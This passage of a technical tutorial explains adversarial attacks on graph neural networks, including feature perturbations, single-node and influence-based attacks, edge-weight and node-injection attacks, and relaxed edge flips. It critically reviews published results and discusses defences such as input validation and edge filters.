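The pattern (0.535, 0.655, 0.535) is u. Averaging cancels much of the perturbation when neighbours change in opposite directions, but little or none of it when they all change in the same direction. Sharing a direction matters more than making each change exactly proportional to √d. On this graph, changing all three nodes equally achieves 99.5% of the optimum.

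The theorem applies to the network without its ReLU. With the ReLU, we can get a valid upper bound by replacing σ₁ with the product of the layers' norms, ‖W₀‖ · ‖W₁‖, because a ReLU never enlarges the difference between two inputs. This bound is often looser because the layers may stretch different directions. Bounds of this kind also motivate defences that constrain the weights, such as the orthonormal weight matrices that *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* (Abbahaddou, 2025) proposes against feature attacks.

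### Large score changes and few mistakes

On a disconnected graph, the optimum is no longer unique. Each connected component has its own version of u, and any combination of them with total length 1 does equally well. For example, the graph could be two separate copies of the three-node path, with ε = 0.25. If the attacker puts the whole budget on one copy, node 2's score there falls by 0.164 and its prediction flips. If the attacker splits the budget equally, each node 2 loses only 0.116 and neither prediction flips. Both attacks move the scores by the same total amount. Putting the entire budget on an isolated node would also be optimal in this sense, but it could change at most one prediction.

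Mafi and colleagues assume a connected graph in their proof, but they list CiteSeer with all 3,327 nodes, and its largest connected component has 2,110. On the full graph, their formula gives one of infinitely many optima.

The objective does not depend on labels or margins, so a change to a score far from the decision boundary counts as much as an equal change to one close to it. ΔX* also shifts every node's scores in the same direction, and only the size of the shift varies. If that direction favours class 3, the attack makes the network more confident about the nodes that really belong to class 3.

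### Attacking one target instead

For a single target node t with true class c and rival class c′, the attacker wants to raise the rival's score relative to the true one. In the linear model, the gap changes by

a_tᵀ ΔX g, where g = W(e_c′ − e_c).

The vector a_t is row t of Â^L and gives every node's influence on the target. The vector e_c has 1 in position c and 0 elsewhere. The best perturbation is ΔX = ε a_t gᵀ/(‖a_t‖‖g‖). Mafi and colleagues derive it as the best rank-one perturbation, but by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality it is also the best perturbation of any rank within the budget. If the attacker controls only some nodes, the entries of a_t for the other nodes become 0.

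On the path, the targeted and whole-graph directions are similar but not the same. With an ℓ2 size of 0.213:

| Attack | Direction | Drop in node 2's score | New score | ℓ2 size of all score changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| targeted at node 2 | (0.612, 0.500, 0.612) | 0.1420 | −0.0012 | 0.209 |
| whole graph | (0.535, 0.655, 0.535) | 0.1394 | 0.0014 | 0.213 |

The targeted attack flips node 2 although it moves the graph's scores less overall. It puts more of the change on nodes 1 and 3 because they influence node 2 more than its own feature does.

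SepAttack, which Mafi and colleagues describe as gradient-free, avoids automatic differentiation, but the matrix a_t gᵀ is exactly the gradient of the linear score gap with respect to X. The targeted version is therefore the same as one FGM step on the linear surrogate.

### Targeted experiments with SepAttack

Mafi and colleagues tested targeted attacks on a trained two-layer GCN with 16 hidden units, choosing 40 correctly classified test nodes per dataset. They repeated the experiment with five random seeds. For binary features, they converted the continuous solution into whole flips by taking the highest-scoring ones allowed. The comparison included Nettack and IG-Attack, which averages gradients along a path between two inputs. In influence mode, the attacker could change only the features of the target's neighbours.

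| Attack | Cora, 1 flip | Cora, 5 flips | CiteSeer, 5 flips | Time per target on Cora |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SepAttack, direct | 13.0% | 23.0% | 19.5% | 5 ms |
| Nettack, direct | 8.0% | 19.5% | 10.5% | 352 ms |
| IG-Attack, direct | 3.5% | 13.0% | 6.0% | 154 s |
| SepAttack, influence | 9.5% | 19.0% | 15.5% | 6 ms |
| Nettack, influence | 6.0% | 16.5% | 10.0% | 407 ms |

SepAttack is about 70 times faster than Nettack. Its advantage in success rate on Cora is less certain, because 23.0% against 19.5% is 46 successes against 39 in 200 attempts (40 targets with five seeds each). SepAttack came first in all 20 combinations of dataset, mode and budget, but these are not independent tests, because the same targets recur at every budget. Its lead on CiteSeer, 39 successes against 21, is more convincing.

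The closed form itself probably doesn't explain SepAttack's lead. In a linear model, the effects of separate feature flips add up, so for a fixed rival class, the best five flips are the five with the largest individual effects. Nettack's flip-by-flip search would find the same five if it used the same weights and had the same flips available. But Nettack normally rules out words that would look odd in a paper, and Mafi and colleagues classify it as an attack with partial knowledge, while their own has full access to the model. Either difference could explain the lead.

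### Whole-graph experiments

PGD does more damage with real-valued perturbations of the whole graph. The table shows how many percentage points a GCN's accuracy falls under a Frobenius budget of 10.

| Dataset | Features | Clean accuracy | SepAttack | PGD, 40 steps | FGM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | binary | 82.6% | 17.2 | 23.0 | 16.0 |
| CiteSeer | binary | 74.6% | 12.5 | 24.1 | 18.1 |
| Cora-ML | real-valued | 85.5% | 57.4 | 76.2 | 50.0 |
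| PubMed | real-valued | 86.1% | 43.7 | 64.1 | 47.8 |

PGD is the strongest attack on all four datasets, and on two of them a single FGM step also beats SepAttack. This is consistent with the theorem, since SepAttack maximises how far the scores move in a linear network, while PGD raises the loss of the actual network. PGD can also push different nodes towards different wrong classes. On Cora-ML it reduces the GCN's accuracy to 9.3%, compared with 28.1% for SepAttack. SepAttack's closed form is still useful where speed matters, since PGD needs a forward and a backward pass at every step.

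The Cora figures depend heavily on the set-up. Under the same nominal budget of 10, accuracy fell to 65.4% here but to 16.0% when Mafi and colleagues tested their defence. The two experiments used different numbers of labelled training nodes, but a difference in feature scaling could more easily produce such a large gap.

To test whether both parts of the formula matter, Mafi and colleagues replaced either u or w₁ with a random vector. Accuracy on Cora-ML was 28.1% with both parts in place, 74.3% with a random u, and 85.4% with a random w₁, almost the same as with no attack. These results confirm that the feature direction is essential. They are weaker evidence about the √d rule, because a random u changes some nodes in one direction and some in the other, so the changes to neighbouring nodes cancel out.

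A better test changes every node equally along w₁. SepAttack beat that version by 3 to 10 percentage points at the full budget, so scaling each node's change by √d helps. But most of the damage comes from choosing a good feature direction and moving all nodes the same way along it. On PubMed, even an attack that spread the budget evenly over all nodes and features did slightly more damage than SepAttack at the largest budget.

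### Transfer to other networks

Mafi and colleagues also computed perturbations on a GCN and applied them unchanged to four other networks: GAT, which learns how much attention to pay to each neighbour; GraphSAGE, which learns to combine a node's features with a summary of its neighbours'; APPNP, which makes predictions, then spreads them over the graph; and JKNet, which combines the outputs of several layers. The transfer ratio is the fall in accuracy on the new network divided by the fall on the original GCN.

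On the real-valued datasets, SepAttack transferred almost perfectly, with ratios of 97.5–101.6% on Cora-ML and 99.5–103.8% on PubMed. The paper attributes this to u depending only on the graph and to networks trained on the same data sharing roughly the same w₁. But PGD and FGM transferred just as well, with every ratio within about 6 points of 100%, so near-perfect transfer is not specific to the closed form. PGD also did more damage than SepAttack to the network it was computed on, and therefore to the other networks.

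Transfer was much worse on binary features. The paper reports a range of 21–69% for SepAttack in its text, but its detailed results range from 20% to 73%.

| Dataset and attack | GAT | GraphSAGE | APPNP | JKNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, SepAttack | 50% | 27% | 52% | 73% |
| Cora, PGD | 79% | 75% | 76% | 92% |
| CiteSeer, SepAttack | 22% | 31% | 20% | 43% |
| CiteSeer, PGD | 66% | 77% | 64% | 88% |

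On Cora, a ratio of 27% means that SepAttack lowered GraphSAGE's accuracy by about 5 points, compared with about 17 for PGD. Mafi and colleagues attribute the weak transfer to differences in w₁ between networks, and suggest that gradient attacks partly avoid this problem because they optimise again at each step. The second part of this explanation is doubtful, because FGM takes only one step and still transferred at 57–91%, and PGD does all its optimising on the original GCN. Gradient attacks may transfer better because they choose a direction for each node instead of using one for the entire graph, but the experiments do not test this.

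### An impossible eigenvalue

SepAttack did best on Texas, Wisconsin and Cornell, three small networks of university web pages from the WebKB collection, in which linked pages usually belong to different classes. On Wisconsin, for example, a GCN misclassified 47.1% of nodes without an attack, 64.7% under FGM, 65.9% under PGD and 73.7% under SepAttack. SepAttack's perturbation lies in the same ball that PGD searches, so PGD failed to find the strongest attack here. PGD's results also varied widely between seeds, with a standard deviation of 22.3 points on Texas.

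Mafi and colleagues explain the behaviour of these graphs by the spectral radius of the normalised adjacency Â (its largest eigenvalue in absolute value), which they report as 2.23–2.30. These values are impossible because, as the proof above shows, the spectral radius of Â is exactly 1 for every undirected graph with non-negative weights. Their own proof relies on this fact. Omitting the self-loops from the degrees would not explain the reported values either, because the radius would then be at most 2.

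A possible explanation is that the software kept the direction of the web links, so the reported numbers could be singular values of directed graphs. For example, suppose eight pages all link to a ninth, which links to nothing. If we add self-loops and normalise by the number of outgoing links, the largest eigenvalue is still 1, but the matrix is no longer symmetric and its largest singular value is about 2.28. If this conjecture is right, the theorem does not cover these three graphs, because its proof needs a symmetric Â, and the best allocation would no longer follow √d. SepAttack's success on them would then be an empirical result that the theorem does not explain.

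### Attacks through a single node

Few attackers can change every node. In a sensor network, for instance, someone might intercept the readings of a few sensors on their way to the central computer. *Budgeted Indirect Adversarial Attack on Graph-Based Anomaly Detection in Sensor Networks* (2025) considers an attacker who alters such readings to hide an anomaly at a different sensor, or to cause a false alarm there. The attacker knows the graph and trains a surrogate model by querying the detector. The features are physical measurements, so small real-valued changes make sense.

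The linear response gives the size of the change such an attack needs. On the path with one layer, flipping node 2 by changing only node 3's feature takes a change of 0.345. Influence usually weakens with distance. With two layers, node 1's score is 0.244, and flipping it takes a change of 0.58 in its own feature or 1.46 in node 3's. *Indirect Adversarial Attacks via Poisoning Neighbors for Graph Convolutional Networks* (2020) proposes a method for altering one node's features to cause the misclassification of a target several steps away.

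In *Single-Node Attacks for Fooling Graph Neural Networks*, Finkelshtein, Baskin and colleagues (2020) tested how much one attacker node can do. They took repeated gradient steps on that node's features alone. For real-valued features, they clipped each change to a maximum size after every step and then kept only the largest changes, to limit the share of features altered. For binary features, they flipped the feature with the largest gradient at each step.

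Finkelshtein and colleagues use one dataset that describes Twitter users by averages of word embeddings. To keep the changes possible in real text, they treat the average as a list of word frequencies multiplied by a fixed embedding matrix, and take the gradient with respect to the frequencies. A change then corresponds to using some words more or less often.

The table shows the share of victims that the network still classifies correctly. Each victim faces its own attacker node, so the figures do not mean that one node lowers accuracy across the whole graph.

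| Attacker node | Cora | CiteSeer | PubMed | Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no attack | 80.5% | 68.5% | 78.5% | 89.1% |
| random node within reach | 71.5% | 47.7% | 74.3% | 85.5% |
| random node at least two steps away | 76.5% | 61.2% | 75.5% | 87.8% |
| node with the largest gradient | 64.4% | 37.5% | 68.5% | 53.9% |
| neighbour with the fewest neighbours | 61.2% | 34.5% | 66.0% | 55.8% |
| the victim itself | 53.4% | 23.4% | 46.3% | 80.1% |

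A random attacker node does modest damage except on CiteSeer, but a well-chosen one does far more. Picking the target's neighbour with the fewest connections requires no access to the model, yet it beat choosing by gradient on three of the four datasets. It works because, in one layer, normalisation weights neighbour j's influence on target t by 1/√(d_t d_j), where d is a node's degree, so the weight is largest when d_j is small.

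The best nodes to perturb depend on how many predictions the attacker wants to change. A well-connected node affects many others weakly, while a poorly connected one affects its few neighbours strongly. This is consistent with the whole-graph optimum, which makes larger changes at nodes with many neighbours.

The normalisation may also explain the odd result on Twitter, where changing a chosen neighbour did much more damage than changing the victim. If a victim has degree 100 and its neighbour has degree 2, the neighbour's weight is 0.071 and the victim's own weight is 0.010. But the Twitter figures for chosen attackers are uncertain, with standard deviations of about 10 points.

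### Choosing several nodes without seeing the model

An attacker who controls several nodes needs to choose ones that don't all affect the same victims. *Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks as An Influence Maximization Problem* (Ma, Deng and Mei, 2021) studies this choice for an attacker who sees neither the model's weights nor its predictions. The attacker may pick a few nodes, excluding the best-connected ones, and adds the same vector ε to the features of each.

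They analyse a GCN that takes a plain average over each node and its neighbours, and assume that every path through the ReLUs is active with the same probability. The expected response is then linear. If B_ji is the influence of node i on node j, the attack on a set S of nodes flips node j when

the sum of B_ji over all i in S > θ_j.

The threshold θ_j is node j's margin divided by the amount the margin would fall if every node received ε. On the three-node path, plain averaging gives node 2 a score of 0.133, and each node has an influence of 1/3 on that score. If the attacker lowers the feature of each chosen node by 0.3, the threshold is 0.133/0.3 = 0.444. Changing one node is not enough to flip the prediction, but changing two is, because their combined influence is 0.667.

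The same rule appears in models of how opinions spread through a social network, where a person adopts an opinion once enough friends have done so. Finding the best set S is NP-hard, and the attacker doesn't know the thresholds, so Ma and colleagues treat them as random. If small positive thresholds are at least as likely as large ones, adding nodes brings diminishing returns, and choosing them greedily, one at a time, is guaranteed to achieve at least about 63% of the largest possible gain in expected mistakes. This guarantee holds only under the assumed distribution of thresholds.

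With uniformly distributed thresholds, the greedy attack maximises the sum over all nodes j of

min(total influence of S on j, a),

where a is a constant. The cap means that further influence on a node counts for nothing once the total reaches a. An earlier method, from Ma, Ding and Mei (2020), in *Towards More Practical Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*, ranks nodes by their total influence, which amounts to removing the cap.

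The cap matters because the nodes with the most influence often influence the same victims. With the best-connected 10% of nodes off limits, a GCN's accuracy on Cora fell from 85.5% to 77.6% when the attacker chose nodes at random, to 75.7% when it ranked them by total influence, and to 68.8% when it used the capped objective. With the top 30% off limits, ranking by total influence did less damage than choosing at random, leaving accuracy at 80.6% instead of 78.9%. SepAttack has a similar weakness to the ranking by total influence, since it also maximises the total shift in the scores and not the number of mistakes.

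The capped objective was only slightly better than an improved version of the earlier ranking, which avoids choosing nodes close together and left accuracy at 70.0% in the 10% setting. The attack has no access to the target model, but it does use substitute models trained on the same dataset. To construct ε, Ma and colleagues trained 20 GCNs of their own, averaged the gradients, and changed the 2% of features with the largest averages. On Cora, these were real-valued changes to binary word features.

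Using the same ε everywhere is simple but wasteful, because a feature change that harms one neighbourhood may do nothing in another. *GAIM* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) chooses the nodes and their feature changes together. The attacker uses a linear surrogate and may change a limited number of features at each chosen node, keeping each between a minimum and maximum value. For each candidate node and each of its neighbours, the attacker looks for the feature change that most favours a wrong class at that neighbour. Because the surrogate is linear, the best value of each changed feature is always its minimum or maximum.

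A node has only one feature vector, however, so the attacker has to use the same change against all its neighbours. Changes that push one neighbour towards class A and another towards class B may cancel when the attacker combines them. For each candidate node, Yang and colleagues therefore take the neighbours it could flip, group them by the wrong class they would move to, and score the candidate by the size of its largest group. They then attack the nodes with the highest scores.

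## Perturbing edge weights

An attack on edge weights changes the normalised adjacency Â, whereas a feature attack changes only the features that Â multiplies. Raising the weight of the edge between nodes p and q lets more of q's features reach p. It also raises p's degree, so p's own features and the messages from its other neighbours count for less. The same happens at q.

### The derivative of Â

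Let w be the weight of the edge between p and q. The graph is undirected, so both degrees d_p and d_q grow by 1 for each unit of w. Differentiating Â_ij = (A + I)_ij / √(d_i d_j) gives the following derivatives, and swapping p and q gives the rest.

| Entry of Â | Derivative with respect to w |
|---|---|
| the edge itself, Â_pq | 1/√(d_p d_q) − (Â_pq/2)(1/d_p + 1/d_q) |
| p's self-loop, Â_pp | −Â_pp/d_p |
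| p's edge to another neighbour k, Â_pk | −Â_pk/(2d_p) |
| any entry that involves neither p nor q | 0 |

The term 1/√(d_p d_q) describes the message along the edge, and all the other terms come from the degrees. Changing an edge's weight can therefore affect a node that isn't at either end of the edge. On the three-node path, an edge 1–3 would carry no message to node 2 in a one-layer network, but increasing its weight would raise the degrees of nodes 1 and 3, which changes node 2's score at a rate of −0.010 per unit of weight.

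With two layers and no ReLU, the scores depend on Â², whose derivative is (∂Â/∂w)Â + Â(∂Â/∂w). This derivative appears in *Adversarial Attack on Hierarchical Graph Pooling Neural Networks*, where Tang, Ma and colleagues (2020) attack networks that discard low-scoring nodes as they classify whole graphs. Differentiating the full loss would be cumbersome, so Tang, Ma and colleagues differentiate the score of a node that the network would normally keep. They then add or delete an edge at that node to lower its score, so that the network keeps the wrong nodes.

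Gradients tend to be largest at nodes with few neighbours because degrees appear in every denominator. *DeepInsight* (2021) draws this conclusion for GradArgmax attacks on a two-layer GCN. The features of the nodes at the two ends of an edge also affect the gradient, so the pattern does not always hold.

### Weakening one edge of the path

Suppose the attacker lowers the weight w of edge 1–2 from its original value of 1. The degrees become d₁ = 1 + w, d₂ = 2 + w and d₃ = 2, so node 2's score is

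0.5w/√((1 + w)(2 + w)) + 0.3/(2 + w) − 0.4/√(2(2 + w)).

| w | From node 1 | From node 2 itself | From node 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.204 | 0.100 | −0.163 | 0.141 |
| 0.5 | 0.129 | 0.120 | −0.179 | 0.070 |
| 0.2 | 0.062 | 0.136 | −0.191 | 0.007 |
| 0.17 | 0.053 | 0.138 | −0.192 | −0.0004 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.150 | −0.200 | −0.050 |

The prediction flips near w = 0.17, before the edge is fully removed. As w decreases, node 1's message weakens and node 2's degree falls. The lower degree gives more weight to both node 2's own positive feature and node 3's negative one.

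At w = 1 the slope is 0.113. If an attacker's code treated the degrees as constants, it would compute 0.204, almost twice as much. Even with the correct slope, the fast gradient attack underestimated the effect of deleting this edge, because the curve gets steeper as the edge weakens, reaching a slope of 0.329 at w = 0. A feature change on the same network has no such curvature.

In an unweighted graph, w = 0.17 in a relaxed attack might represent an 83% probability of deleting the edge. Deleting the edge also flips the prediction.

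### New edges against weakened ones

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *What Does the Gradient Tell When Attacking the Graph Structure*, use fractional weights to explain why gradient attacks mostly add edges. Their example is a node with n₁ neighbours of its own class and n₂ of another, where n₁ > n₂. The model's confidence in the correct class is simply n₁/(n₁ + n₂). An attacker with a small weight δ to spend has two useful options:

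- A new edge of weight δ to the other class lowers the confidence to n₁/(n₁ + n₂ + δ).
- Weakening an edge to the node's own class by δ lowers it to (n₁ − δ)/(n₁ + n₂ − δ).

For very small δ, the new edge does n₁/n₂ times as much damage as the weakened one. This ratio is 3 for a node with three neighbours of its own class and one of the other. The advantage is smaller for whole edges. In this example, adding an edge lowers the confidence from 0.75 to 0.60, while deleting one lowers it to 0.67. If n₁ exceeds n₂ by only one, adding and deleting a whole edge do equal damage, though the gradient is still larger in magnitude for the addition.

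The calculation assumes that the model uses plain averaging with no self-loop and that there is a suitable node to connect to. On the three-node path, node 2 already has edges to both other nodes, so the attacker does better by deleting one. In a graph with real-valued weights, the attacker may not need a new edge, since strengthening an existing edge to the other class by δ has the same effect. This is because only the total weight per class matters in this model.

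### Weighted edges to new nodes

In March 2026, Kohli and Sikdar published *PEANUT*, an evasion attack that connects new "virtual" nodes to the graph with weighted edges and leaves the existing edges unchanged. The attacker must see the model's output for every node once, but needs no learned weights, gradients, training data or surrogate model. In node classification, these outputs are the class scores or log-probabilities. In predictions about whole graphs, they are the node representations that the network computes internally before combining them, which an outsider would rarely see.

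The attack on a graph of N nodes runs as follows, where r sets the budget.

1. Run the model on the clean graph and collect the outputs in a matrix Z with one row per node.
2. Compute b, the leading eigenvector of ZZᵀ. It has one entry per node and picks out the strongest common pattern in the outputs.
3. If most entries of b are negative, reverse all the signs.
4. Create rN new nodes with all-zero features. Set the budget Δ to √(rN × average degree), rounded down.
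5. Give each new node the same set of edge weights, proportional to b and scaled so that all the new weights together have Frobenius norm Δ. Replace negative weights with 0.

Nodes with all-zero features can still change a two-layer network's predictions, because they collect features from the real nodes in the first layer and pass the mixture back in the second. Let B be the block of new weights in the normalised adjacency matrix. For the simplified graph convolution (SGC), which is a GCN without the ReLU, the outputs of the real nodes change by exactly BBᵀXW. If ‖B‖_F ≤ Δ, this change has size at most Δ²σ₁, where σ₁ is the largest singular value of XW. The attacker reaches this limit by making every column of B proportional to the leading eigenvector of (XW)(XW)ᵀ. Doubling Δ therefore quadruples the maximum change, whereas doubling a feature perturbation in a linear network only doubles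 its effect.

This optimum requires W, so the black-box attack substitutes Z for XW. Kohli and Sikdar justify the substitution with an inequality, but its upper bound is the same for every B of a given size, so it can't show that one B is better than another. The experiments are more persuasive, because the black-box attack moved the outputs about as far as the version that uses W.

New nodes also raise the degrees of the nodes they join. If a zero-feature node joins node 1 of the three-node path with weight 19, node 1's degree rises from 2 to 21. Node 1's contribution to node 2 falls from 0.204 to 0.063, and node 2's score drops to −0.0003. In an unweighted graph, the attacker would need to connect 19 new nodes to node 1 to get the same result.

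### Results on citation graphs

The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy an SGC lost. The random attack also uses weighted edges to new nodes. The last column gives the loss from the best of four earlier node-injection attacks under the same nominal budget.

| Dataset and clean accuracy | New nodes | Eigenvector weights | Random weights | Best earlier attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, 86.9% | 1% | 0.7 | 0.9 | 2.2 |
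| Cora, 86.9% | 5% | 41.6 | 33.3 | 28.3 |
| CiteSeer, 73.4% | 1% | 0.2 | 0.3 | 2.0 |
| CiteSeer, 73.4% | 5% | 8.9 | 6.4 | 10.3 |
| PubMed, 83.0% | 1% | 6.3 | 7.9 | 13.3 |
| PubMed, 83.0% | 5% | 35.5 | 29.4 | 20.1 |

With 1% new nodes, the eigenvector attack is weaker than random weights on all three datasets. With 5% new nodes it is stronger, but random weights alone cause most of the same effect. Much of the attack's power seems to come from being allowed to attach small weights to a large share of the graph.

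This permission is so valuable because the budget, Δ, limits a Frobenius norm. On Cora with 5% new nodes, Δ is 25, using the paper's average degree of 4.9. (The paper's dataset summary lists Δ² as Δ.) With binary edges, that budget allows 625 new connections. With continuous weights, an attacker can instead put a weight of 0.041 on every one of the 365,580 possible connections between 135 new nodes and 2,708 real ones. These weights total about 15,100, roughly three times the total edge weight of the original graph.

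Some software expects the owner to supply the normalised matrix instead of A. If the attacker can edit that matrix directly, adding two nodes can reduce Cora accuracy from 86.9% to 27.7%. The macro F1 score, which averages performance over the classes, falls to 6.2%. A network that put every node into one class containing 27.7% of the test nodes would score exactly these two values, so the model has almost certainly stopped distinguishing between nodes. The budget of 3 is very large for a normalised adjacency matrix, whose eigenvalues never exceed 1 in absolute value. A new block of norm 3 can raise the largest eigenvalue to about 3, so the altered matrix may not correspond to any graph with non-negative weights.

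The attack's effect also depends on how a network combines messages. With 5% new nodes on Cora, accuracy fell by 39.0 points for a GCN and 50.3 for GIN, which adds up its neighbours' messages, but by only 3.1 for GraphSAGE, which averages them. When Kohli and Sikdar swapped the two rules, GIN lost 4.7 points and GraphSAGE 49.3. Averaging divides by the total weight, which limits how much the new edges can add. But this protection depends on the new nodes having zero features. When they had random positive features, GraphSAGE lost 54.5 points.

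### Non-negative and binary weights

An eigenvector usually has both positive and negative entries, and the theoretical optimum uses all of them. The attack sets negative weights to 0, after first reversing the signs where that keeps more of the weights, so the published accuracy figures don't depend on negative edge weights.

Requiring binary edges weakens the attack more. The discrete version keeps the k largest entries for each new node, where k is Δ divided by the number of new nodes, rounded, and at least 1. But the weights of every new node are proportional to the same vector b, so the k largest entries always belong to the same real nodes. Taken literally, the rule would attach all 135 new nodes on Cora to a single paper, with little effect on the rest of the graph. *PEANUT* reports results for the discrete version only for predicting numerical properties of small graphs such as molecules,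 and leaves improving it to future work. The main results on citation graphs therefore do not show how well the attack works when the attacker can only add binary edges.

### A test on traffic forecasts

Traffic forecasting is a fairer setting for fractional weights, because the model is designed to take them. The nodes are road sensors. The weight between two sensors decreases with distance, and small weights are set to 0. Kohli and Sikdar attacked STGCN, which combines graph convolution with convolution over time, and measured its forecasts one hour ahead. The table gives the mean absolute error before the attack and the increase at the largest budget. The degree attack gives each sensor a weight proportional to its degree.

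| Sensor network | Sensors | Clean error | Eigenvector weights | Random weights | Degree weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEMS-BAY | 325 | 1.79 | +0.83 | +0.46 | +1.12 |
| PEMSD7(M) | 228 | 3.24 | +5.16 | +3.48 | +4.92 |
| PEMSD7(L) | 1,026 | 3.49 | +2.28 | +5.21 | +6.22 |

The forecasts are vulnerable to new weighted edges, which more than double the error on PEMSD7(M). The eigenvector contributes less. The degree attack needs no model output and was stronger on two of the three networks. On the largest network, random weights did more than twice as much damage as the paper's attack, although the paper describes its attack as better than random perturbations here.

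An attacker could not carry out this attack by installing fake sensors either, and would have to alter the weight matrix itself. A physical sensor has a fixed location and would have noticeable edge weights only to nearby sensors, while a virtual node can connect to sensors all over the network.

### Attacking predictions of edge weights

In some applications, the model predicts edge weights as well as using them as input. *IGA-LWP*, published by Pu and colleagues in January 2026, attacks such models by changing the weights of some existing edges so that the model mispredicts the weight of another. The attacker might be a data publisher hiding a sensitive relationship, or a recommender system user who controls only their own accounts' interactions.

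The surrogate model is SEA, a graph autoencoder with self-attention. It describes each node by its edge weights and by counts of neighbours shared with other nodes, combines these descriptions over the neighbourhoods of both ends of an edge, and outputs a predicted weight. A weight therefore enters SEA much as a feature would, and does not pass through the degree normalisation of a GCN. For each target edge, the attack works as follows:

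1. Take the squared difference between the target's true weight and SEA's prediction as the loss.
2. Compute the derivative of this loss with respect to every weight, and average the two entries for each pair of nodes.
3. Choose the existing edge with the largest absolute derivative. Raise its weight if the derivative is positive and lower it if it is negative.
4. Compute the derivatives again on the altered graph, and repeat.

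Chen and colleagues' fast gradient attack has the same structure, but adds or removes whole edges. In the main experiments, the number of repetitions is half the sum of the degrees of the target link's two end nodes. The attack has a global version, which may change any edge, and a local version, which may change only edges next to the target link.

Pu and colleagues tested four networks: connections between neurons and reactions between metabolites in the worm *C. elegans*, co-authorship among network scientists, and messages between students. They targeted ten edges in each run and averaged the results over ten runs. They measured error as the root mean squared error on weights rescaled to between 0 and 1.

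| Network | Error: clean | Error: global | Error: local | Correlation: clean | Correlation: global | Correlation: local |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 0.190 | 0.321 | 0.301 | 0.42 | −0.12 | −0.11 |
| Metabolites | 0.100 | 0.210 | 0.184 | 0.66 | −0.14 | 0.04 |
| Co-authors | 0.070 | 0.106 | 0.109 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Messages | 0.187 | 0.313 | 0.309 | 0.52 | −0.22 | −0.12 |

On three networks, the global attack eliminates the positive correlation between predicted and true weights. Changing the same number of random edges anywhere in the graph hardly affects the error. On the neuron network, for example, it rises from 0.1896 to 0.1904. The edges chosen using the gradient are clearly more influential than random ones. Graphs altered by the gradient-based attack also raise the errors of three other predictors, based on DeepWalk, node2vec and a GCN, more than graphs altered by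 the baseline attacks do.

Pu and colleagues' claim that the changes are small is harder to judge. A local attack can alter about half of the weights around the target. The paper describes each step as proportional to the gradient in the text but as a fixed amount ε in the algorithm, and it gives no value for the step size. The attack can also choose the same edge repeatedly, so the steps can add up.

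The rescaling makes the size of a perturbation even harder to interpret. Before training, each weight w becomes e^(−1/w). An increase from 0.8 to 0.9 in the rescaled weight corresponds to going from about 4.5 messages to 9.5, while an increase from 0.37 to 0.47 corresponds to going from 1 message to about 1.3. Users can only send whole messages, so the smallest possible increase from one message is to two, which has a rescaled weight of 0.61, but the gradient attack doesn't enforce this restriction.

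### When fractional weights are a real threat

For Cora and other unweighted graphs, the owner can block fractional edges by checking that every entry of A is 0 or 1. *PEANUT* works on these graphs only if the software lacks this check. Software can accept fractional edges by accident, because although GIN and GraphSAGE normally use only the list of neighbours, common implementations add up the neighbours' features with the matrix product AX, which works with any numbers. This weakness in input handling is worth fixing, and the fix does not reduce accuracy.

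A defender cannot require every edge weight to be 0 or 1 when the weights are data. Weights can record the number of messages or synapses, how strongly proteins bind, the power flowing through a transmission line, or how close two road sensors are. Rejecting fractions, or rounding them to 0 and 1, would discard information that the model needs.

The owner can look for suspicious edges instead, though the results depend on the filter. Kohli and Sikdar tested two filters on Cora with 5% new nodes, whose features they copied from random papers. The Jaccard filter, which removes edges between nodes with few features in common, cut the loss of accuracy to 0.4 points at its stricter setting. It also lowered clean accuracy from 86.9% to 83.5%, because it removed genuine citations too. Replacing A with a low-rank approximation did not help, and accuracy still fell by about 35 points. This is probably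 because the attack gives every new node the same pattern of weights, which adds a block of very low rank to A that the approximation tends to preserve.

When edge weights are measurements, the attacker also faces limits that a norm budget does not capture. Someone who falsifies a power reading may be able to raise or lower it, but a user who sends messages can only raise the count, because old messages can't be taken back. Suppose each edge of the three-node path stands for ten messages, which the owner records as a weight of 1. The attacker can't weaken edge 1–2, but can strengthen edge 2–3, whose slope is −0.163. Based on the gradient, nine more messages would flip node 2, but it actually takes 13, because each extra message also raises the degrees at both ends and so adds less than the one before.

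## Relaxing edge additions and deletions

In an unweighted graph, the attacker can only add or delete whole edges, and there are far too many combinations to try. Changing 5% of Cora's edges means choosing 271 of its 3,665,278 pairs of nodes, which can be done in more than 10^1,200 ways. A relaxed attack avoids this search by allowing fractional edges and following gradients.

### From flips to fractions

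Xu and colleagues write the altered adjacency matrix as

A′ = A + C ∘ S,

where ∘ multiplies entry by entry. C_ij is 1 if nodes i and j have no edge and −1 if they have one. S contains one flip variable s_ij for each pair, 1 for a flip and 0 for no change, and the budget ε limits their sum.

The relaxation lets every s_ij take any value from 0 to 1 and keeps the limit on the sum. The attack then repeats three steps:

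1. Run the network on the fractional graph A′ and compute the gradient of the attack loss with respect to every s_ij.
2. Move all the s_ij a fixed multiple of the gradient in the direction that makes the attack stronger.
3. Return to the nearest point where every s_ij lies between 0 and 1 and the sum is at most ε.

On the three-node path, the attacker wants to lower node 2's score of 0.141 with a budget of one flip. The variables (s₁₂, s₂₃, s₁₃) all start at 0, where the gradient of the score is (−0.113, 0.163, −0.010). With a step size of 4, the first update gives (0.45, −0.65, 0.04), which step 3 changes to (0.45, 0, 0.04). The slope for edge 1–2 is steeper on the new graph, so the second update takes s₁₂ past 1. Step 3 then gives exactly (1, 0, 0), which deletes edge 1–2 without any rounding.

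Other restrictions are easy to add. For example, the attacker can confine the attack to the edges of certain nodes by fixing s_ij at 0 for all other pairs.

### Returning to the budget

Suppose a gradient step leads to (0.9, 0.6, 0.1) and the budget is 1. The sum is 1.6, which exceeds the budget by 0.6. The attacker finds the nearest allowed point by subtracting the same number μ from every entry and then clipping the results to between 0 and 1. Subtracting 0.2 from each entry gives (0.7, 0.4, −0.1), but clipping the negative entry to 0 raises the sum to 1.1. Subtracting μ = 0.25 gives (0.65, 0.35, −0.15), which clips to (0.65, 0.35, 0) and has a sum of exactly 1.

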